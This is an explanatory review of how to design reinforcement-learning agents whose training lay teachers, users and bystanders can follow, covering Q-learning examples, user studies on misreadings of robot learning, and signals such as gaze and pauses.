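# Designing learning algorithms that non-technical people can follow during training

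## What a layperson needs to see while an agent learns

A learning agent is a program or robot that changes its behaviour through experience or teaching. Engineers follow its training through measures such as error rates and reward curves, which most people who will live or work beside such agents cannot read. A lay observer is a person without training in machine learning who watches an agent learn, as its teacher, its user or someone affected by it. This person has to guess from the agent's behaviour alone what it has learned so far, what it is trying to do and how sure it is. The design problem is to build a learning algorithm that lets lay observers judge all three correctly during training.

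People act on their guesses about what an agent knows, wants and will do, a picture that researchers call a mental model. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle game with coloured tokens. The teachers wrote down what they meant to teach, and a language model compared this with what the robot had learned. One teacher intended "different shapes and colors" but laid out tokens in three colours and only two shapes, so the robot learned only the rule about colours. Teachers who received feedback about this gap taught significantly better than those who received feedback about the robot's performance or no feedback. The paper attributes such gaps to projection, in which people assume that the machine learns roughly as they do. Much of the work on this problem consists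 of making people's mental models more accurate.

### One robot, one room, one update

Much of the research uses reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from numerical rewards. For example, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, simulated a cleaning robot in a room of 8 by 8 squares with two patches of dirt, some vases and an exit. The robot earns 0.5 points for cleaning a patch, once per patch in each run. Breaking a vase takes away 1 point. Reaching the exit earns 1 point and ends the run, and the robot starts again. Each situation, or state, is defined by the robot's square and which patches it has already cleaned. With 64 squares and 4 combinations of cleaned patches, there are 256 states.

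The robot begins with no information about where anything is. It keeps a table with one number, called a Q-value, for every possible move in every state. The Q-value is the robot's current estimate of the total future reward from making that move in that state, with later rewards counting for a little less than immediate ones. The robot's policy, its current rule for choosing an action in each state, is to make the move with the highest Q-value nine times out of ten and pick a move at random the rest of the time. The random picks let the robot learn about moves that don't currently look best, which is called exploration. Without exploration, a robot that has found a passable route might never find a better one.

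Learning consists of correcting the table after each move. In Q-learning, the standard algorithm that Hilpert and colleagues used, the correction takes two lines:

TD error = reward + 0.95 × (best Q-value in the next state) − (old Q-value)

new Q-value = old Q-value + 0.1 × TD error

The temporal-difference (TD) error is the gap between a Q-value and the better estimate available one step later. The discount, 0.95, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate, 0.1, limits how much any single experience changes the robot's estimates.

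Suppose the robot, after much wandering, steps onto the exit for the first time. The Q-value of that last move is still 0. The reward is 1, and the best next value is 0 because nothing follows the exit. The TD error is 1 + 0.95 × 0 − 0 = 1.0, and the Q-value rises from 0 to 0.1.

Reaching the exit is a major event for the robot, but the person watching just sees the run end and the robot go back to the start, where it wanders about much as before. With four directions to move in, the robot's table has 1,024 entries, and reaching the exit has changed one of them. That entry matters only when the robot next stands on the same square with the same patches clean. Thomaz and Breazeal pointed out in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* that this delay is difficult for human teachers, because a reward does not affect a Q-learner's choices until the agent returns to the state where it earned the reward,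 which can take a very long time.

The news of the exit also travels slowly. If the robot happens to finish three runs with the same last three moves, and meets no dirt or vases on them, the Q-values develop like this:

| Visits to the exit | Last move | Second-to-last move | Third-to-last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0095 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.271 | 0.0266 | 0.0009 |

Each visit to the exit carries the value back by one more square. The shortest route between opposite corners of the grid has fourteen moves, so on such a route the exit doesn't affect the first move until the fourteenth visit at the earliest. Before then, a very attentive observer might notice the robot's last steps becoming surer, but someone watching only its first move would see no sign of learning.

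The robot learns as much from failures as from successes. The run in which it first breaks a vase looks like a disaster, but the break gives a TD error of −1.0, a correction exactly as large as the one from the exit. Hilpert and colleagues tracked the size of the TD errors over 300 runs and found the highest peaks within the first 2,400 moves, before the robot's reward had visibly begun to rise. The reward held steady from about move 2,500, but smaller corrections continued in waves that gradually shrank. Someone watching only the robot's behaviour would therefore have thought it aimless when it was learning fastest and finished when it was still learning. These figures come from one small room and a simple lookup table, and the timing would differ in a larger task. The same mismatch can still occur there, because any agent that stores what it learns in estimates of value can change those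 estimates before it changes its actions.

### Why training is harder to follow than a finished model

An analyst can spend a week explaining a finished model, and the explanation will still hold afterwards because the model no longer changes. During training, an explanation may be out of date within minutes. For example, "The robot has no preferred direction at the start" is true of the cleaning robot after one visit to the exit but may be false after fourteen. The observer also wants to know how the agent is changing, which a single snapshot can't show.

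Researchers often work with checkpoints, which are copies of the agent saved at particular moments in its training. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained a cleaning robot for 10,000 runs, saved a checkpoint every 500, and edited the results into a 94-second video. Some viewers still concluded that the robot was not learning at all. The method is sensible for a study, but a person standing beside a real robot gets no such time-lapse. In *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft technical standard for transparency, Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) say that transparency may be very difficult to design into some systems, including those that learn continually.

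Some of a learner's mistakes are also deliberate. If the cleaning robot picks one move in ten at random, a fourteen-move route will contain at least one random pick about 77 per cent of the time, even when the robot's table is perfect. An observer who sees the robot turn away from the exit cannot tell whether it is exploring or has a wrong estimate. A teacher should leave exploration alone, at least where nothing can break, but should correct a wrong estimate early. Designers usually switch exploration off in a finished system, so an odd move there is at least evidence that the policy itself is odd.

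The third difference helps the observer, who can still intervene during training. It also means that a person's understanding of the agent affects what the agent learns. Thomaz and Breazeal watched 18 people train Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot, to bake a cake by sending her rewards. They had expected the trainers to tire and send fewer rewards as the session went on. Instead, the trainers sent more over the first three quarters of the sessions, and many explained that they thought their feedback was helping. Many also tried rewarding particular objects and gave up, several because it "did not seem to be working". They were right, since the algorithm treated those rewards like any others. A wrong conclusion would have changed their teaching just as readily, so an explanation for a teacher has to be both correct and quick.

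### What the teacher, the user and the bystander each have to decide

Lay observers differ in what they can do about the agent, and so in what they need to see.

The teacher has the most decisions to make. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of training and asked how they would help. The 204 answers covered what would prompt them to step in, what they would try to change, what signal they would send, and what overall plan they would follow. The signals included praise, punishment, corrections, demonstrations and plain information, such as a map of the room. Some people would deliberately do nothing, to avoid disturbing a robot that was improving by itself. Each of these choices depends on a judgement about the robot's internal state. For example, holding back makes sense only if the robot is still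 improving, and a map helps only if the robot lacks one. Because the participants could not act on their advice, the study shows designers what teachers want to decide but not how well they would decide it.

A user has to decide whether to rely on the agent today, and for which tasks. The owner of the cleaning robot wants to know whether they can safely leave it alone in the room with the vases. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a care robot that can answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?", so that a vulnerable person can predict how it will behave. A robot's answer can change as it learns, so the answer needs a date, and the user needs to know when it has changed.

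Bystanders did not choose the agent and may meet it without warning. They have to work out whether it is a machine, whether to keep their distance, and whether to object. Under the draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe, a system should identify itself as a machine at the start of an encounter and, at higher levels, also give warnings and disclose what data it records. Bystanders can also teach an agent without knowing it. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in a public space whose reward was the time people spent near it, so anyone who lingered was training it to hold people's attention. People in that position would presumably want to know that the machine is learning from them.

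The draft standard rates transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each group, so a system can score high for users and low for the public. The other groups are safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers, all of whom are experts. The standard has no separate group for lay teachers, whose misunderstandings directly affect what the agent learns.

### Transparency, legibility and predictability

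Writers on the subject use these words loosely, and the differences affect what a designer builds.

Winfield and colleagues define transparency as a transfer of information that is honest, relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour, and in a form meaningful to the person who receives it. For a learning agent, it is more useful to measure transparency by how accurately an observer can tell the agent's goal, knowledge, reasons and way of learning. For example, a floor plan might colour a square red wherever a cleaning robot's estimates have turned negative. If the owner can correctly tell from the plan that the robot has found the vase by the window but not yet the one by the door, the robot is transparent about that knowledge. If the owner thinks red means "dirty", the robot remains opaque even though the display is honest.

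Legibility is a property of behaviour, and legible motion lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated legibility from predictability, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out both definitions at length. In their example, a robot hand reaches for a green object close to a red one. The hand swings out, away from the red object, so the observer can name the target long before the hand arrives.

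Predictable motion is what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Someone who has heard that the robot will fetch the green object expects its hand to go straight there. But for much of that straight reach, the hand could just as well be heading for the red object, so an observer who doesn't know the goal would struggle to infer it early. Legible motion makes the goal easy to infer, and in ambiguous scenes a movement can be predictable but not legible, or the reverse. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this to handwriting. People write neatly when others have to read the result but fall back on habit in a diary, where a friend would expect to find a scrawl.

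Both definitions assume an agent that has a goal and pursues it sensibly. An agent early in training often does neither, so an observer can't infer anything from its random moves. Legibility also covers only part of what a lay observer needs. The cleaning robot could make it obvious that it was heading for the dirt without showing its owner whether it had learned about the vase in its path.

### Behaviour as a message, and signals taken from the model

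Habibian and colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit ways of communicating an agent's learning to people. Their example is a robot arm that learns from a person how to assemble a chair.

In implicit communication, people learn about the robot from behaviour that is already part of the learning protocol, without a purpose-built display. For example, a robot arm shows two possible movements, one carrying a chair leg towards the table and the other carrying it away, and asks which is better. The teacher gathers that the robot has yet to learn where the leg should go. Teachers also learn about the robot when they take over after it has gone wrong, or when they push the arm onto a new path and feel it push back. Habibian and colleagues observe that the researchers behind such protocols were often aiming for efficient learning, and the communication was a side effect. Small technical choices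 can interfere with this communication. If the robot collects many corrections before updating once, the teacher may be unable to tell which correction made the difference.

In explicit communication, the system extracts a signal from the learned model and presents it to the person. The chair robot might highlight on a screen the two regions where it has learned to place the leg. In what Habibian and colleagues call pre-hoc methods, designers make the model readable from the start, for example by using a decision tree or by splitting a door-opening task into reaching, turning the handle and pulling. Post-hoc methods leave the learning algorithm unchanged and process its results. Some identify critical states, where departing from the policy would reduce the reward most. Others fill in sentence templates, so that a factory robot can report that it inspects a part when the size or shape is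 wrong.

The first visit to the exit is a strong argument for explicit signals. The TD error is 1.0 at that moment, but the agent's behaviour shows almost no sign of it, so an observer can find out in time only from a signal taken from inside the algorithm. Such signals also introduce a new source of error. A decision tree fitted to a neural network afterwards is simplified and may omit some of what the network does. A display of critical states can overwhelm people if it includes many and mislead them if it includes few. Behaviour shows what the agent actually does, even if people misread it. The two approaches combine well. For example, a robot that asks its teacher to compare two movements can also mark on a screen the places where it is unsure.

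### Where the idea came from, and the order of the work

The proposal to treat all this as part of the learner's design goes back to the MIT Media Lab in the mid-2000s, where Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal called their programme socially guided machine learning. They modelled it on how adults teach children. The adult adjusts the task to the child, and the child's glances, hesitations and expressions show the adult what the child has understood. Most machine learning at the time treated the learner as a black box that took in data, and the human as a source of labels or rewards. In her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz (2006) argued that engineers should design for the performance of the human and the machine together, and described transparency as an output channel through which the learner guides its own teacher. Thomaz and Breazeal added transparency to standard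 Q-learning, along with a separate channel for the teacher's guidance and a quicker response to negative feedback. In their version, the agent looks at the objects it is choosing between before it acts, and the pause gives the teacher a chance to step in, which an explanation added after training cannot do.

For a designer who takes up this approach today, the work falls into four steps:

1. Find out what the intended observers misread, by showing them the agent in training and asking them what they think is going on. Teachers, users and bystanders may each need a study of their own.
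2. Choose a mechanism that addresses the misreading. The available ones include signals of what the agent is about to do and how sure it is, displays of learning progress, questions from the agent to its teacher, behaviour that makes its purpose plain, rules that people can read, and notes in ordinary language.
3. Test the result on laypeople, and measure whether they judge the agent more accurately or teach it better. Liking the display is a different matter.
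4. Keep the display faithful, so that it goes on reflecting what actually drives the agent's learning and behaviour. This takes repeated checking, because the agent behind the display keeps changing, and because training can reward an agent for looking as if it has learned.

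## Finding out what lay observers misread

Designers who know how an algorithm works can't easily guess how its behaviour looks to someone who doesn't, so the work starts by showing laypeople the raw learning behaviour, with no display added, and recording what they conclude. Until recently, researchers mostly studied this indirectly, by watching people teach. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert and colleagues argue that this makes it hard to isolate what the teacher understood, because the teacher's expectations shape the feedback, which then changes what the robot does. Their participants instead watched a robot learn and imagined teaching it, but could not intervene.

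### Nine people thinking aloud

The researchers began with nine interviews. Five participants were bachelor's students who had encountered reinforcement learning before, and four had no background in it. After a short introduction to the subject and an example video, they watched a Q-learning agent in FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which a small elf crosses a frozen lake tile by tile and has to avoid the holes. For about 45 minutes, they said aloud what they noticed about the agent's learning. The interviewer asked what was happening "in the brain of the agent" and what reasons it might have for its behaviour.

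The transcripts contained 264 separate statements. Grouping them by meaning produced four themes: the agent's goals (23 mentions), its knowledge (36), how it makes decisions (50) and how it learns (18). These themes cover about half of the statements. Other topics, such as the agent's feelings or eyesight, came up too rarely to form themes.

Some of the inferences had no basis in the algorithm. For example, one observer thought that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although nothing in the reward concerned safety. The elf and the word "brain" may have encouraged people to treat the agent as a person, so the researchers removed both from their next study. They also found that people who saw the training as six short clips made about three times as many statements as people who saw two uncut videos.

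### A questionnaire that a designer can reuse

The larger study had 34 participants aged 19 to 65, recruited through the online panel Prolific. They watched the cleaning robot, with its table of Q-values, and a robot arm that learned to push a box of medication across a table to where a patient could reach it. The arm used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm for continuous movements that estimates values with a neural network instead of storing them in a table. Including the arm let the researchers check that the themes were not specific to one task or one simple algorithm.

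A designer can repeat the procedure with another agent:

1. Train the agent until it succeeds reliably (five successful runs in a row in the original study) and save checkpoints at regular intervals. For the arm, this meant one checkpoint every 1,000 steps over 100,000 steps.
2. Film the agent acting from each checkpoint, join the recordings in order, and cut the film into three equal clips for early, middle and late training.
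3. Give participants a lay introduction to reinforcement learning, then tell them the robot's task and what earns or costs it reward. Ask them to watch as a teacher would.
4. After each clip, which they can replay, ask how much of the task the robot has learned, in per cent. Then ask what they think is happening in the video.
5. Ask what goals and knowledge the robot has, how it makes decisions and how it learns. For each theme, also ask how relevant it is on a scale from 1 to 7. Finish by asking how they would help the robot.
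6. Split the answers into single statements, group those that mean the same, name the groups, and check them against the full set of answers.

Four people tried out the questionnaire before the main study, and participants typically took about an hour. Splitting the answers matters because people mix several thoughts in one sentence. Hilpert and colleagues' *Teaching is a Process*, which draws on the same data collection, quotes a participant who would "encourage shorter, more precise movements" because the robot sometimes moved too dramatically. That answer contains an observation, an aim and a piece of advice.

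The study catalogued what people inferred but did not mark each inference as right or wrong. Marking them would make the method more useful for design, and designers can do it if they save the agent's value estimates and TD errors with every checkpoint. A single researcher also did most of the coding, though colleagues reviewed the themes at length. A second, independent coder would show whether the groups are stable.

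Because participants were briefed, the study may understate how much an unprepared observer would misread. All 34 knew the rewards and had just read an introduction to reinforcement learning, whereas a visitor who meets the cleaning robot in a hallway knows neither the rewards nor how reinforcement learning works. If the eventual users will get no briefing, a study should include some participants who don't get one either.

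### What people saw in the learning

The researchers asked 34 people four questions about each of six clips, then split their 816 responses into 1,105 statements. Each theme had four sub-themes, one of which was always the absence of the thing in question.

| Theme | Sub-themes | Example from a participant |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving the task; doing it well (quickly, accurately, safely); learning about the surroundings; no goal | "Map the area out in more detail" |
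| Knowledge | What the task requires; how to carry it out; what the surroundings contain; too little knowledge | "it has learned what furniture is" |
| Decision making | Undirected or random; based on experience; based on expected outcomes; no decisions | "by deciding to repeat movements that have been successful" |
| Learning mechanisms | Exploring; feedback; reasoning and memory; no learning | "the robot learns by practicing" |

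Participants rated all four themes as relevant at every stage of training. This is weak evidence that people naturally think in these four categories, because the questionnaire asked about each by name. The interviews are better evidence, though they involved only nine people. The sub-themes are more useful to a designer because participants supplied the content themselves. The sub-themes also changed during training. Early on, people often said the robot lacked knowledge or was getting to know its surroundings, but by the last clip such statements had almost disappeared.

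Many answers credited the robots with abilities they didn't have. One participant believed the cleaning robot had "split the room into four quadrants" and worked through them in order. Others thought a robot decided where to go by seeing objects. The cleaning robot's algorithm receives only the robot's current square and cleaning record, so it has no representation of the whole room or of quadrants. Participants explicitly attributed machine learning or reinforcement learning to a robot in only eight cases, even though they had all just been introduced to the idea.

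### Three ways of missing the learning

In *Grounding Insight*, Hilpert and colleagues re-examined the 816 responses and 204 answers about how participants would help, looking for misunderstandings that could mislead a teacher. They describe three patterns, and in each the observer underestimates the learning process.

Observers often mistook exploration for a failure to learn. They wrote "It didn't learn anything" or "The robot seems to be making its decisions randomly". The second comment is partly correct, because early in training even the robot's non-exploratory moves are close to arbitrary. But a robot moving at random can still learn, because its wandering brings it to the exit, the dirt and the vases.

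Other participants accepted that the robot was learning but overlooked gradual gains, or expected results too soon. One wrote, "An accidental movement reached the goal". That was probably true, but the robot also learns from such accidents. Another saw the robot gain knowledge over its attempts but thought it "then vanishes" when the robot made a new error. During live training, a single error is poor evidence of forgetting, because exploration can cause one at any time.

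In the remaining pattern, observers thought the robot had ranked its subgoals wrongly and become stuck on one of them. For example, one participant called avoiding furniture "clearly a primary goal" and added that the robot got stuck when furniture was in the way. The robot actually estimates a single total of future reward, in which the exit, the dirt and the vases all count, and has no ranked list of goals.

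The order in which the robot learns may explain the impression that it cares more about vases than about reaching the exit. Hitting a vase once lowers the value of that move from 0 to −0.1, so the robot immediately ranks it below the alternatives, which are still at 0. Reaching the exit affects the values of moves at the start of the route only after many visits. For some time, the robot may therefore avoid vases it has hit without heading for the exit.

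These patterns are a sound basis for design, but they don't show how common each mistake is, because the paper illustrates them with quotations and gives no counts. The researchers were also looking for a problem that a new signal could address, and they later built such a signal, called Insight, from the TD error.

### Good judges of ability, weaker judges of improvement

The same 34 people judged progress well on average. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose steadily from clip to clip. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner early on and the arm as faster later, which matched the robots' actual learning curves. These results are compatible with the claim that observers miss learning, although the two seem contradictory.

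Hilpert and colleagues based the actual learning curves on the reward the robots collected. The participants therefore matched a measure of visible success, whereas the misreadings concern learning that does not yet show in behaviour. An average can also be right when some individuals are badly wrong. The clips made progress easier to see than it would be in real life, because each half-minute clip of the cleaning robot represented more than 3,000 runs.

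Lay observers can judge fairly well how good an agent is today and still miss that it is getting better. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) had 37 people train a virtual dog over eight game days to follow a path to a house. After each day, the trainers rated the dog's ability and how much it had improved since the day before. Their ability ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with the dog's true ability (1 would be a perfect match), but the correlation for improvement was only 0.44. Ho and colleagues suggest that people need more observations to judge a change in ability than to judge ability itself.

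The trainers were also wrong about their own influence. The researchers had scripted the dog's improvement in advance, so the feedback had no effect. Yet every trainer rated the dog as at least somewhat responsive and rated their own teaching above the middle of the scale. People can come to believe their teaching works when an agent just happens to improve during it.

### What teachers mean by a reward

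To find out what people expect a learner to do with their feedback, researchers have to let them teach it, not just watch it. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) reports the first study with Sophie, a simulated kitchen robot that 18 people trained to bake a cake. The trainers used the mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to make the reward about that object. The instructions described both kinds of message as feedback.

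Many trainers used object rewards to tell Sophie what to do next. While Sophie faced the shelf, 15 of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or an empty tray standing on it. There is no reason to praise an empty bowl on a shelf, so Thomaz and colleagues interpret such a reward as a hint to pick the bowl up. For eight trainers, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object that Sophie had last used. The Q-learning algorithm treated these hints as feedback on what had just happened, so a trainer pointing Sophie towards the bowl could strengthen an unrelated action.

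The trainers also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8 per cent of their rewards were positive. Most trainers already leaned towards praise in the first quarter of the session, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement does not explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have wanted to encourage Sophie as they would a child or a colleague, and several trainers said they believed she would learn better from praise. Alternatively, people may have given up on criticism because she didn't visibly react to it. A separate button for encouragement would help in the first case, and an immediate reaction to criticism, such as undoing the last action, would help in the second.

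The trainers got some things right. Many described Sophie as improving in stages, with large gains all at once, which is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside. But they rated their experience with machine learning at 3.7 out of 7 on average, which the researchers call above average, and individual ratings varied widely. Complete novices might take longer to reach the same understanding. The results led the team to plan a new version of the game in which Sophie looks back and forth between objects when she is unsure.

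Ho and colleagues examined more closely what people mean by a reward. A teacher might use rewards as reinforcement, which the learner will try to collect, or as communication, to tell the learner "that was right" and leave it to work out the intended behaviour. The two uses lead to different behaviour when a learner can earn more rewards by retracing its steps. Suppose an owner praises a dog (+0.5) for each step forward along the path, gives it a treat (+1) for entering the house and does nothing when it steps back. The direct route takes four steps and earns 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5. A dog with ten steps available can step back and forward again three times before going in, and earn 6 × 0.5 + 1 = 4. A dog that maximises reward will therefore delay going in, while one that takes the praise as a sign of what its owner wants will go straight home.

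In one experiment, 39 people gave feedback on single moves by 24 different dogs, and 36 of them created at least one loop of moves that a dog could repeat for a net gain in reward. Participants also judged which combinations of treats, praise, scolding and shocks a dog would accept, and by their own estimates the longer loops gave a net gain. In three further experiments, with 180 people each, participants taught algorithms that learned in real time. They succeeded with learners that treated feedback as a sign of right and wrong. Reward-maximising learners learned to stay on the path, but many then kept collecting praise there and never went in. Participants could have broken the loop by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps, but there was no sign that they did so more for these learners than for the others. The results were similar when the learner was presented as a four-year-old boy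 instead of a dog.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) complicates this account. Several hundred people taught virtual dogs to walk home from any of four tiles in a row. Each dog started next to the door, so the teacher had to coax it away from home before teaching it to return. People did best with Q-learners that ignored future rewards and changed their estimates in large steps, succeeding with about half of these dogs. Success fell to between 22 and 25 per cent when the learner gave future rewards nearly full weight, with a discount of 0.9. It was only 26 to 33 per cent for learners that added up or averaged the feedback on each move, which loosely resemble those that Ho's participants taught easily. These learners may have done poorly because the task requires the teacher to reverse earlier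 lessons, and old feedback in a sum or an average makes that harder.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that people expect a learner to be predictable and to respond immediately to the latest reward. The cleaning robot, with a discount of 0.95 and a learning rate of 0.1, is nearly the opposite.

The study also shows why designers should look for misreadings before they choose a display. All the teachers could see the dog's current Q-values and planned moves, drawn as arrows on a "brain scanner". For half of them, the scanner also previewed how a reward would change the values before they sent it. The preview made no significant difference to how often teachers succeeded, though successful teachers who had it needed slightly fewer steps. No group taught without the scanner, so its effect is unknown. Still, about half or more of the dogs in every group failed to learn the task, even though the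 scanner showed their values accurately. To make use of it, teachers had to know how values spread from tile to tile.

### Measuring the gap for a particular lesson

Interviews and questionnaires reveal general misconceptions, but a teacher may have the right general idea and still be wrong about one lesson, like the teacher who meant to teach shapes and colours but whose examples taught only colours. To detect such cases, Richter and colleagues developed the Mental Model Mismatch score, which measures the gap between what the teacher says they intended and what the robot learned. The system can compute the score during teaching, so it can alert the teacher to the gap in time to add a better example.

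Feedback based on this gap improved people's teaching but not their own reports of how well they understood the robot. A designer who asked only "Do you understand what the robot has learned?" would have missed the benefit. It is safer to ask people what they think the agent has learned and compare their answers with what it has actually learned.

The score covers less than the observer studies because it concerns only the content of a lesson, not whether a teacher has mistaken exploration for failure. It also requires a learner whose knowledge can be compared with a sentence. This comparison is manageable for a rule about coloured tokens but much harder for a table of a thousand Q-values.

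Each of these misreadings implies something that the design has to provide, whichever mechanism the designer then chooses:

| What people misread | What is happening in the learner | Requirement for the design |
|---|---|---|
| They take exploration for an absence of learning | Some moves are random on purpose, and failures change the estimates too | Mark exploratory moves, and show when an experience has changed the agent's estimates |
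| They overlook gradual gains, or see one error as lost knowledge | Values spread over many runs before behaviour changes | Compare the agent with its earlier self over a long enough period, and keep single errors in proportion |
| They think the agent has ranked its subgoals wrongly | One total covers all rewards, but the agent learns about some of them sooner | Show what the agent has learned about each subgoal, separately from what that subgoal is worth |
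| They credit the agent with sight, plans or motives it lacks | The algorithm works only from the inputs it receives | Make plain what the agent can sense and remember |
| They reward an action they hope to see next | The algorithm credits the reward to what has just happened | Provide a separate channel for guidance, and show which action each reward affected |
| They praise every correct step and expect the agent to grasp the purpose | A reward-maximising agent may circle to collect more praise | Treat feedback as a sign of right and wrong, or warn the teacher when a loop pays |
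| They believe that their feedback caused an improvement | The agent may have improved for other reasons | Show whether a piece of feedback changed the policy |
| They assume that their examples taught what they intended | The agent learned a different or narrower rule | State what the agent has learned in a form the teacher can check against the intention |

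## Showing what the agent is about to do and how sure it is

A teacher who wants to prevent a mistake has to step in before the agent acts. The people who rewarded an empty bowl on the shelf were trying to influence Sophie's next action, but nothing on the screen showed which actions she was considering. An agent can reduce this guesswork by showing its likely next action a moment before acting. If it also shows how sure it is, the teacher can tell whether it needs help.

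The learner already has the information needed for such a signal. A Q-learner can find the actions whose Q-values are nearly tied for best. A robot that learns from demonstrations can assign a probability to each rule its teacher may be following and use these probabilities to predict what the teacher will do next. The designer has to turn these numbers into a glance or a pause that an untrained person understands.

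### Looking at each option before acting

Thomaz added gaze to the Q-learning algorithm behind Sophie, the simulated kitchen robot. Teachers could already send guidance by right-clicking on an object, which told Sophie to use it next. With gaze included, each of Sophie's turns runs as follows:

1. Find the action with the highest Q-value in the current state, and every other action whose Q-value lies within a fixed margin of it.
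2. Look for one second at the object that each of these actions involves. Skip any action that involves no object.
3. If the teacher has clicked on an object, choose at random among the actions that involve it. Otherwise choose at random among all actions, giving those with higher Q-values a better chance.
4. Carry out the action and wait briefly for a reward.
5. Update the Q-value of that action in the usual way.

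Suppose Sophie faces the shelf and the margin is 0.05. Picking up the bowl has a Q-value of 0.30, picking up the tray 0.27, and picking up the flour 0.10. Sophie looks at the bowl and then the tray for one second each, then acts. If the teacher clicks on the bowl during those two seconds, Sophie uses the bowl. If the value for the bowl rises to 0.50 later in training, Sophie looks only at the bowl and acts after one second, so the teacher sees her speed up as she learns.

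The number of near-ties is a rough measure of uncertainty. An untrained agent values every action at zero, so it looks at everything. But a well-trained agent may also look back and forth between two objects because either would do, and the teacher can't tell this from ignorance. Sophie can also appear sure after a single lucky reward, if it raises one action's value well above the others. A designer could correct for this by also counting how often the agent has tried each action and lengthening the look when the count is low.

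Sophie's final choice is partly random, so she may also use an object she hasn't looked at. Her gaze shows the leading candidates before she decides. For the cleaning robot, it would be better to make the random pick first and mark it with a separate signal, so that observers don't mistake exploration for failure.

### Guidance with and without gaze

Thomaz put the game on the web and collected data from more than 75 people. To test the gaze, she compared two groups of players, both of which could send rewards and guidance. For one group, Sophie looked at the objects as described. For the other, Sophie waited the same length of time before every action. Thomaz noted how many actions Sophie was choosing between whenever a player sent guidance. She classed three or more choices as high uncertainty and three or fewer as low uncertainty. The web version never offered more than five choices.

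Players who saw the agent's gaze gave 48 per cent of their guidance when uncertainty was high, compared with 36 per cent for players who did not see it. When uncertainty was low, the shares were 79 per cent with gaze and 85 per cent without. Thomaz concludes that gaze helped people match their guidance to the agent's needs.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. The two classes overlap, since a moment with exactly three choices counts as both high and low uncertainty. Every message falls into at least one class, so subtraction separates them:

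| Choices open to Sophie | Share of guidance with gaze | Share of guidance without gaze |
|---|---|---|
| One or two | 52% | 64% |
| Exactly three | 27% | 21% |
| Four or five | 21% | 15% |

The published comparisons therefore both reflect a single shift towards moments with more choices, and neither confirms the other. Thomaz also used one-tailed tests, which detect a difference only in the expected direction. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if gaze had no effect, was 0.027 at high uncertainty and 0.015 at low uncertainty. Ordinary two-tailed tests would double these to 0.054 and 0.03, so the result at high uncertainty would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

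A more serious difficulty is that gaze changed how long Sophie waited. She could look around for five seconds when she had five candidates, but for one second when she had one. In the group without gaze, she waited the same time however uncertain she was. Someone who ignored the gaze and clicked at random moments would still have sent more guidance when Sophie was very uncertain, because more of the waiting time fell then. The experiment supports the combination of looking and waiting, but it doesn't show that people understood the looks. Testing the effect of waiting alone would require a version of Sophie that waits one second per candidate while staring straight ahead.

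Pauses can be useful even without gaze. In a Japanese article on the importance of pauses when teaching robots, Tanaka, Ozeki and colleagues (2010) describe an experiment in which people taught AIBO, a robot dog, to shake hands. In one condition, the dog hesitated for a long time early in training and for less time as it learned. In the other, it waited for a constant, medium time. The shrinking delay made learning significantly more efficient and made the dog seem easier to teach. People may have read the long delays as doubt, or they may just have used the extra time when the dog most needed instruction. This difference matters if the designer wants the teacher to understand the agent and not just teach it better, and the only way to find out which explanation is right is to ask the teacher.

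### A robot that shows which lesson it has received

A robot has to see and hear a lesson correctly before it can learn it correctly. *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) examines what happens when a robot shows people whether it has understood them. The robot, Leonardo, has an expressive face and body. Twenty-one people taught it the names of three coloured buttons by pointing and speaking, checked that it knew them, and asked it to switch them all on. Leonardo ran without a hidden human operator, so it sometimes missed a gesture or misheard a phrase.

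In one version, Leonardo looked at whichever button the person pointed to and looked back at the person when it had finished. If it couldn't make out what the person had said, it shrugged and looked puzzled. In the other version, it stared straight ahead, except for a glance at a button just before pressing or pointing to it. It nodded or shook its head only in answer to a direct question.

The researchers discarded three sessions, two because of malfunctions and one because the participant lost track of the task. That left nine sessions for each version. Thomaz's thesis gives the fullest analysis:

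| Measure (averages) | With signals | Without signals | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task, all sessions | 105 s | 176 s | 0.082 |
| Time for the whole task, sessions with at least two errors | 112 s | 293 s | 0.008 |
| Requests for the robot to point to a button, all sessions | 1.4 | 6.9 | 0.015 |
| Time to teach the names, sessions with at least two errors | 65 s | 250 s | 0.003 |

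The overall saving of 71 seconds is not significant at the usual threshold. The much larger saving in sessions with errors comes from very few people. The averages in the thesis are consistent only if six sessions with signals and four without had at least two errors. Grouping sessions by their number of errors is also risky because the signals may have changed how many errors occurred. People without the signals asked Leonardo to demonstrate its knowledge about five times as often as people with them. This is firmer evidence because it covers all 18 sessions.

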